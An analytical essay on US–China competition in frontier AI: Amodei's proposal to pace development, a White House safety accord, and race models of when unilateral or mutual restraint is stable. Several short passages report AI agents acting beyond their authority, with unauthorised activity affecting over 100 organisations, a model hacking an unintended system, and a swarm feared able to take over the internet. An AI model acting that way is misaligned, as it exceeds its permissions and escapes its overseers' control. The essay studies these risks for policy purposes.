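Both clauses would apply to an American rival as much as to a Chinese one, although supporters of including China can cite them as evidence that developers will not hold back while their rivals do not. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest competitors, so each would still face competition from the other even if every Chinese developer accepted the same rules. Axios describes the American laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all slowed down but none wants to go first.

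In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies addressed this problem in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their argument that no single company or country can slow things down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace, but did not call for an immediate pause.

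Some Chinese developers reason the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he held up training, other companies' models "would develop all the same", according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He was explaining why he kept working on systems that he expected to match him at his own job within a year.

The events of the summer don't quite fit this logic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole industry should agree on shared safety standards, but that his company acted alone. Developers seem willing to accept a delay of some weeks on their own when they have a recent accident to explain, but that is weak evidence that they would accept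 a delay of a year.

### Amodei's essay and its reception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped developing AI. On 12 September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his emphasis changed because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the agents at Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

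Amodei does not want companies to halt training. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
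2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei writes in the essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. But he also says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian quotes his conclusion that they should keep their lead "as large as possible". To protect that lead, he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan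 (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The American rule of November on remote access did much of what he asked on data centres.

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Trump did not support it, and KPBS reports that he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instincts were right in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

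Beijing criticized the essay rather than welcoming it as an advantage for China. The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

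The American critics were reacting to the slowdown and the Chinese ones mainly to the chip controls. Amodei needs both, because in his plan the controls protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible. The plan is coherent from an American point of view, but it gives China little reason to cooperate, because Beijing would be agreeing to slow down when the other side had promised to keep it as far behind as possible. China Daily left room for narrower agreements, saying the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. The dialogue in New York went ahead on 20 September, eight days after the essay appeared.

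### How much delay the lead would cover

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, arguing against any delay because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If they would always want a larger lead than the current one, measuring the lead can't settle whether to slow down.

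The "every month counts" argument depends on Chinese progress continuing at the same speed if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, estimating that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, buy cheaper versions of the same training data a few months later, and pick up ideas that others have already shown to work.

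How much of their lead American companies would lose depends on the kind of delay. If they held back each new model for six more months of safety tests, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead more, though ChinaTalk judges that it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

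The benefit to China may already be shrinking, which would weaken this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data others can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, and delaying those releases will do less to slow it. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round these defences.

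Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. Several companies share that computing power, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. He thinks this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, an American company could give up part of its lead to work on safety and still match the Chinese pace afterwards. His argument would be weaker if China pooled its resources in a single project or if export controls failed.

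Parrack assumes that slowing down is a good idea on safety grounds, and both estimates rely on thin evidence about how computing power turns into progress. People who argue against slowing down have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale AI had signed the White House commitments and scored 37 per cent.

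Nearly all of this argument is about a deliberate slowdown, which none of the eight promises of 2023 required. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. A few weeks of red-teaming before a release would make little difference to a lead of that size.

### The White House accord

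On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is voluntary and fills one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

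The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking whether companies did what they said. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose lenient ones. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers includes publishing their findings. Amodei's own first step would give evaluators more access than the accord does. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows for governments to turn these measures into law later.

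Signing will cost the companies some money and require them to show an auditor a few secrets. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economist's study of competition between laboratories, points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. A company that took the first layer seriously could still lose time, because a model hacking into the wrong system is what interrupted OpenAI's work that summer.

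The six American companies signed the accord even though no Chinese company made the same promises. Either they did not think these controls would put them at much of a disadvantage, or they did not expect anyone to enforce them. Both may be true, because the accord is weak.

### Whether safety brings in customers

Companies often say safety is good for business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially". Anthropic's high score in the Wang study is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that customers buy its models because they are good at writing software. Nobody in this dispute has distinguished between the two explanations, for instance by checking whether customers left OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

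Chinese companies seem to have won customers from American ones on price, which suggests that trust in a model's safety does not strongly affect which one customers choose. Tom's Hardware reports that many users have moved to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro because they cost less, although American and British testers had found the safeguards on Kimi K3 and on earlier DeepSeek models poor. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but this gap is weak evidence that customers care about safety, because most of the six give their best models away.

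Restraint has not reliably brought market access. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said it was the only frontier company that refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. Anthropic gave up those sales for the sake of national security. Nine months after the policy began, in June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order on Anthropic's two newest models. The department cited security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks. During those weeks, Anthropic lost more of its market because of the US government's order than because of any of the promises it made in 2023.

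There is better evidence that poor safety is expensive. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, rebuild its research systems and throw away a planned release. A developer that avoided this would have an advantage even if no customer chose it for being safe.

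## What race models say about leaving a rival out

American developers' safety delays have lasted weeks, so their record is little guide to what would happen if they held back for a year while Chinese developers carried on. Researchers study that question with race models, in which rivals trade safety against the chance of being first. Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, so the dates and percentages they produce are not reliable forecasts. The models are useful for working out when it is dangerous to hold back alone, and what a rival would have to accept to remove that danger.

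### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution makes a team less competitive. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

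A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

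*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity, because at any higher level the follower would gain by overtaking. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader chooses complete safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, but it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. The table varies one factor at a time. Its last two rows apply the same reasoning to safety promises, which Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out.

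| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead 0.3, enmity 0.6 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead rises to 0.45 | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |
| Enmity falls to 0.4 | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |
| Leader alone promises 0.75 | Follower | Just under 0.45 | Just over 55% |
| Neither team may go below 0.45 | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |

The fourth row shows unilateral restraint, which turns out as badly as its critics fear. The leader promises more safety than it can provide while staying ahead, so it loses the race to a less careful team, and a disaster becomes slightly more likely than if the leader had promised nothing.

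In the last row, both teams are under the same rule, and the leader can be as careful as it wanted to be. Even a lenient rule is enough. A minimum of 0.45 is below what the leader chooses anyway, but it stops the follower from racing recklessly. The follower would still gain by breaking the rule, so the result depends on someone checking that it complies.

A larger lead and lower enmity both raise the leader's safety in this example, but a policy that improves one may worsen the other. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology and merging projects would give a rival the secrets that opponents of cooperation want to protect.

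### Knowing how close the rival is

One finding in the same paper seems to count against openness. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas for a race in which capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 2, so talent and resources can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

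| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The entries are chances of disaster. Of the three cases, the safest is always the one in which each team knows no one's capability, not even its own. Such a team can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change who wins, but it does know that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, two teams that see they are nearly level each have a strong reason to cut precautions. Still, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

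On this model, telling Beijing exactly how good American systems are could make both sides less careful, and so could learning exactly how good Chinese systems are. But anyone can test a released AI system, and research groups already publish estimates of how many months apart the two countries are, so governments cannot go back to knowing nothing. They can still choose whether to disclose what their companies have built but not released.

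The number of teams matters more than information in this example. Leaving China out of a consultation does not reduce that number, because its developers race either way. Most of the five teams in a real race might well be American.

### When hidden progress is the danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

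They call it pacing when firms advance no faster than safety does. Whether it can last depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, and no agreement to pace would hold.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

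Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they release a model. This makes no difference when danger is low, because pacing fails anyway, or when danger is high, because pacing survives however long the progress stays hidden. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if rivals find out quickly. Otherwise, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival's response cannot remove. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

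Pacing can withstand much longer secrecy when racing is more dangerous. With the growth, profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a constant rate of disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety, pacing is impossible below a disaster rate of 0.5. At 1.0 or above, it is possible however long each side takes to see the other's work. The longest delay it can withstand is about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. So two governments that think racing is only moderately dangerous need to see each other's unreleased work almost at once, while two that think it is very dangerous can tolerate a good deal of secrecy.

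The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a rival can do with information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions only once, so a team that learns the race is close has a reason to cut them and no later chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, so one firm can hold back on the condition that the other does too, and it needs information to know whether the other is still holding back.

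The kind of information also differs. Armstrong and colleagues consider how capable each team is, whereas pacing only requires a firm to know whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory has not exceeded a limit without reporting how good its best model is. That would provide the benefit Fudenberg and Koh describe with less of the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe.

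In the model, when one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader slows or stops while the follower races until it catches up, and then they advance together. The leader will do this if the danger is great enough and safety is not too far behind. But officials in Washington want the largest lead they can keep, so they would be unlikely to sign an agreement that required them to give it up.

### How long a leader can stop alone

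The economist Li Gan starts from an unequal pair of countries and lets the leader stay ahead. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower makes progress in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

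*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

If the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, it advances by about 16.7 points a month. If 13.3 of those points come from the leader and 3.4 from its own research, *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 0.133. The formula gives a catch-up time of 1.59/0.133, or 12 months. The follower covers the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the second half, when it has little left to learn from the leader. A follower that made all its progress through its own research would maintain its speed and catch up in six months.

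Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time. He took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much the follower must depend on the leader. In his full model, that is 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If Chinese developers depend less than that on American ones, or if American companies get better at hiding what rivals can learn from their models, a leader that halted would have less time before the follower caught up.

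In Gan's scenario, a leader that stops alone for 12 months and keeps doing safety research considerably lowers the global chance of catastrophe. The table compares this with a pause by both countries. It has two columns of results because they depend on an assumption about the end of the race.

| Course of action | Catastrophe, if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Catastrophe, if both countries go on to finish |
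| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first year of a pause, the rival's participation lowers the risk by only two percentage points. A mutual pause is valuable mainly because it can last longer, since a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead. Gan's model is more favourable to unilateral restraint than *Racing to the Precipice* because its leader has unused lead time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' leader is already as careful as its lead allows.

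Both results assume the leader knows how large its reserve is. If it thinks it has 12 months but has six, it will not discover the mistake until it has lost the race.

How a country restrains itself also matters. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows American development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule takes effect late, when systems are most dangerous, and lets a careless rival catch up then. A steady limit on research computing combined with much more safety research lowers the chance to 41 per cent. Both results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger.

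### What holds a mutual pause together

Gan models the pause as a game with four outcomes. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances in secret while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring gives the other country a chance to discover cheating in time to restart its own programme, in which case the cheat gets only 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is 32 per cent, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, and no longer beats honest restraint. At the start of the pause, inspectors could provide that chance even if they took 31 months on average to find a secret programme. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and many people would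 not consider such an agreement safe.

The arrangement weakens with time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

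| Change to the main example | Countries can sustain the pause until |
| --- | --- |
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
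| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Gan assumes a 36-month pause. By month 31.8, too little time is left for a secret programme to catch up before everyone restarts, so the game no longer describes the situation. Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

These dates do not estimate how long a real agreement would last, because Gan chose the four payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and writes that no evidence guides their values. The dates depend heavily on those values. Gan also runs the game with the risks from his own scenario, in which a full-speed race by one country has a 75 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The pause can then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 racing is so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to restart. If the chance is 25 per cent,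 cooperation is worth so little that the pause can hardly begin.

His cost of monitoring covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not what a country loses by letting a rival's inspectors see its data centres, which governments seem to mind most. Including that loss would shorten every period in the table. He also treats a temporary lead by the follower as decisive, although in his main example the leader would still finish first after a scheduled restart. The dates are harder to believe than the general results, which are that cheaper and faster monitoring helps, and that an agreement that works when countries sign it may fail two years later with no change in the visible gap.

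### How people play the race

The players in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, using 471 volunteers recruited online. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the volunteers.

Pairs of volunteers played rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player's risk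 rose with how often they chose Unsafe. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players in the 90 per cent group were no more careful than those in the 60 per cent group (a negligible standardised effect of 0.03), and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. But the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, with standardised effects of just over 0.3.

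The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. If a player had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 83 per cent higher than if both had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into about 57 per cent. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than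 losers, as expected, since Unsafe moves are faster.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is weak evidence that players who fall behind cut corners, and better evidence that people respond to a rival's last move. The second finding fits Fudenberg and Koh's view that one side's restraint depends on the other's. Players could see their rival's every move, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment did not test what happens when a rival can hide these. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it. Governments facing a shared disaster might be more careful, or each might rely on the others to be careful.

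### What each degree of inclusion would change

Whether talking to a rival helps depends on which game the two countries are playing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper that had not gone through peer review, sort the possibilities for two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in their model. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, and on how far apart the two are:

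| Name in the paper | What the states do |
| --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing looks suicidal |
| Trust | Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because falling behind looks worse than the danger |

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, which would move the two states away from Preemption. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

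A government that is only *informed* receives news but makes no promise. The content of the news matters more than the fact of sending it. The new line between Washington and Beijing is meant to carry warnings of incidents like an AI agent entering a hospital network. Such a warning reveals little about which side is ahead, and it could keep enmity down by stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular briefings on the abilities of unreleased models are riskier if neither side has agreed to any limit, because they could show two close rivals how close they are. Once a limit exists, however, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need prompt news about unreleased work.

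None of these models includes consultation. Asking a government for its opinion changes neither its speed nor what its rival can see. Consultation could still lower enmity, and by the formula Δ/*e* a small reduction would let the leader be slightly more careful. This argument for consulting China assumes that being asked about a text makes a government less hostile, or that being left out makes it more so. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect.

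A *signatory* makes a promise that nobody checks. In Gan's game that promise is worth nothing, because each country does better by advancing no matter what it has signed. It is worth more in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, and at Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate level of danger. In both cases, each country would keep to a pause if it expected the other to, so a public promise can determine which of two stable outcomes they reach. The volunteers tended to copy each other, which suggests that such an understanding could last once it had begun, and that one visible breach could end it.

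The results for demanding rules change only if the rival is a *party to verification*. Checks can stop the follower from dropping below an agreed minimum, shorten the time in which it can race undetected, and create the chance of discovery that Gan's pause depends on. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches a similar view without a mathematical model. He argues that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his paper builds on a proposed international agreement to prohibit the largest training runs.

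In Gan's model, chip controls and verification can support each other. A follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time and makes a pause cheaper to monitor. If the two countries had equal computing power, the pause could not start at Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs, though it could at half that cost. Anyone who wants a verified agreement with China therefore has some reason to keep the controls at first. However, the model has no term for enmity, and the controls are one of Beijing's main grievances.

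### A guideline that slows nobody much

In these models, unilateral restraint is dangerous when a developer stops work or takes far more care than its lead allows. The 2023 White House commitments required neither. Any lasting slowdown to American developers from keeping them was probably far below 10 per cent.

In the simple version of Gan's model, with the follower getting about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader, a slowdown by the leader shrinks the gap from 6 months to 5.8, where it settles. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need 11.2 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader stays ahead because a follower that relies largely on the leader's discoveries slows down too.

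Even without any diffusion, a rival six months behind would need five years to catch up with a leader moving at 90 per cent of its former speed, assuming steady progress on both sides. If AI systems soon do most AI research, an early delay could grow, and the follower might overtake sooner. Even then, only a much more burdensome rule than the 2023 one would produce the result that opponents of safety guidelines describe. In Gan's full model, which includes accelerating research, the leader keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, which is about an eighth of the leader's full speed.

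In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader that chooses a safety level even slightly above Δ/*e* is certain to lose. Real races are less exact, since nobody knows a rival's position precisely. But even in the model, a leader can sometimes make a modest safety promise without putting itself at a disadvantage. The leader in the worked example chooses a safety level of 0.5, so promising never to go below 0.3 would not hurt it, whether or not its rival promised the same.

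If the follower also had to stay above 0.3, the leader could raise its own safety to 0.6 with no risk of losing. Leaving Chinese developers out of a light guideline therefore forgoes a safety benefit more than it handicaps American companies. To get that benefit, someone would have to check that the Chinese developers complied, and the 2023 text provided for no checks. Barnett accepts that rules that mainly require companies to report results may not need close monitoring of training, but adds that such rules also give less assurance.

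One of the eight promises, to guard unreleased model weights, should have lengthened the American lead. Stolen weights and leaked methods are a form of diffusion, and in Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion raises the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Guarding weights alone would not halve diffusion, because much of it comes from published research and from models that anyone can use. Still, this safety measure gives a country more time to be careful, with or without its rival's agreement. The sixteen signatories showed less evidence of keeping this promise than any of the other seven.
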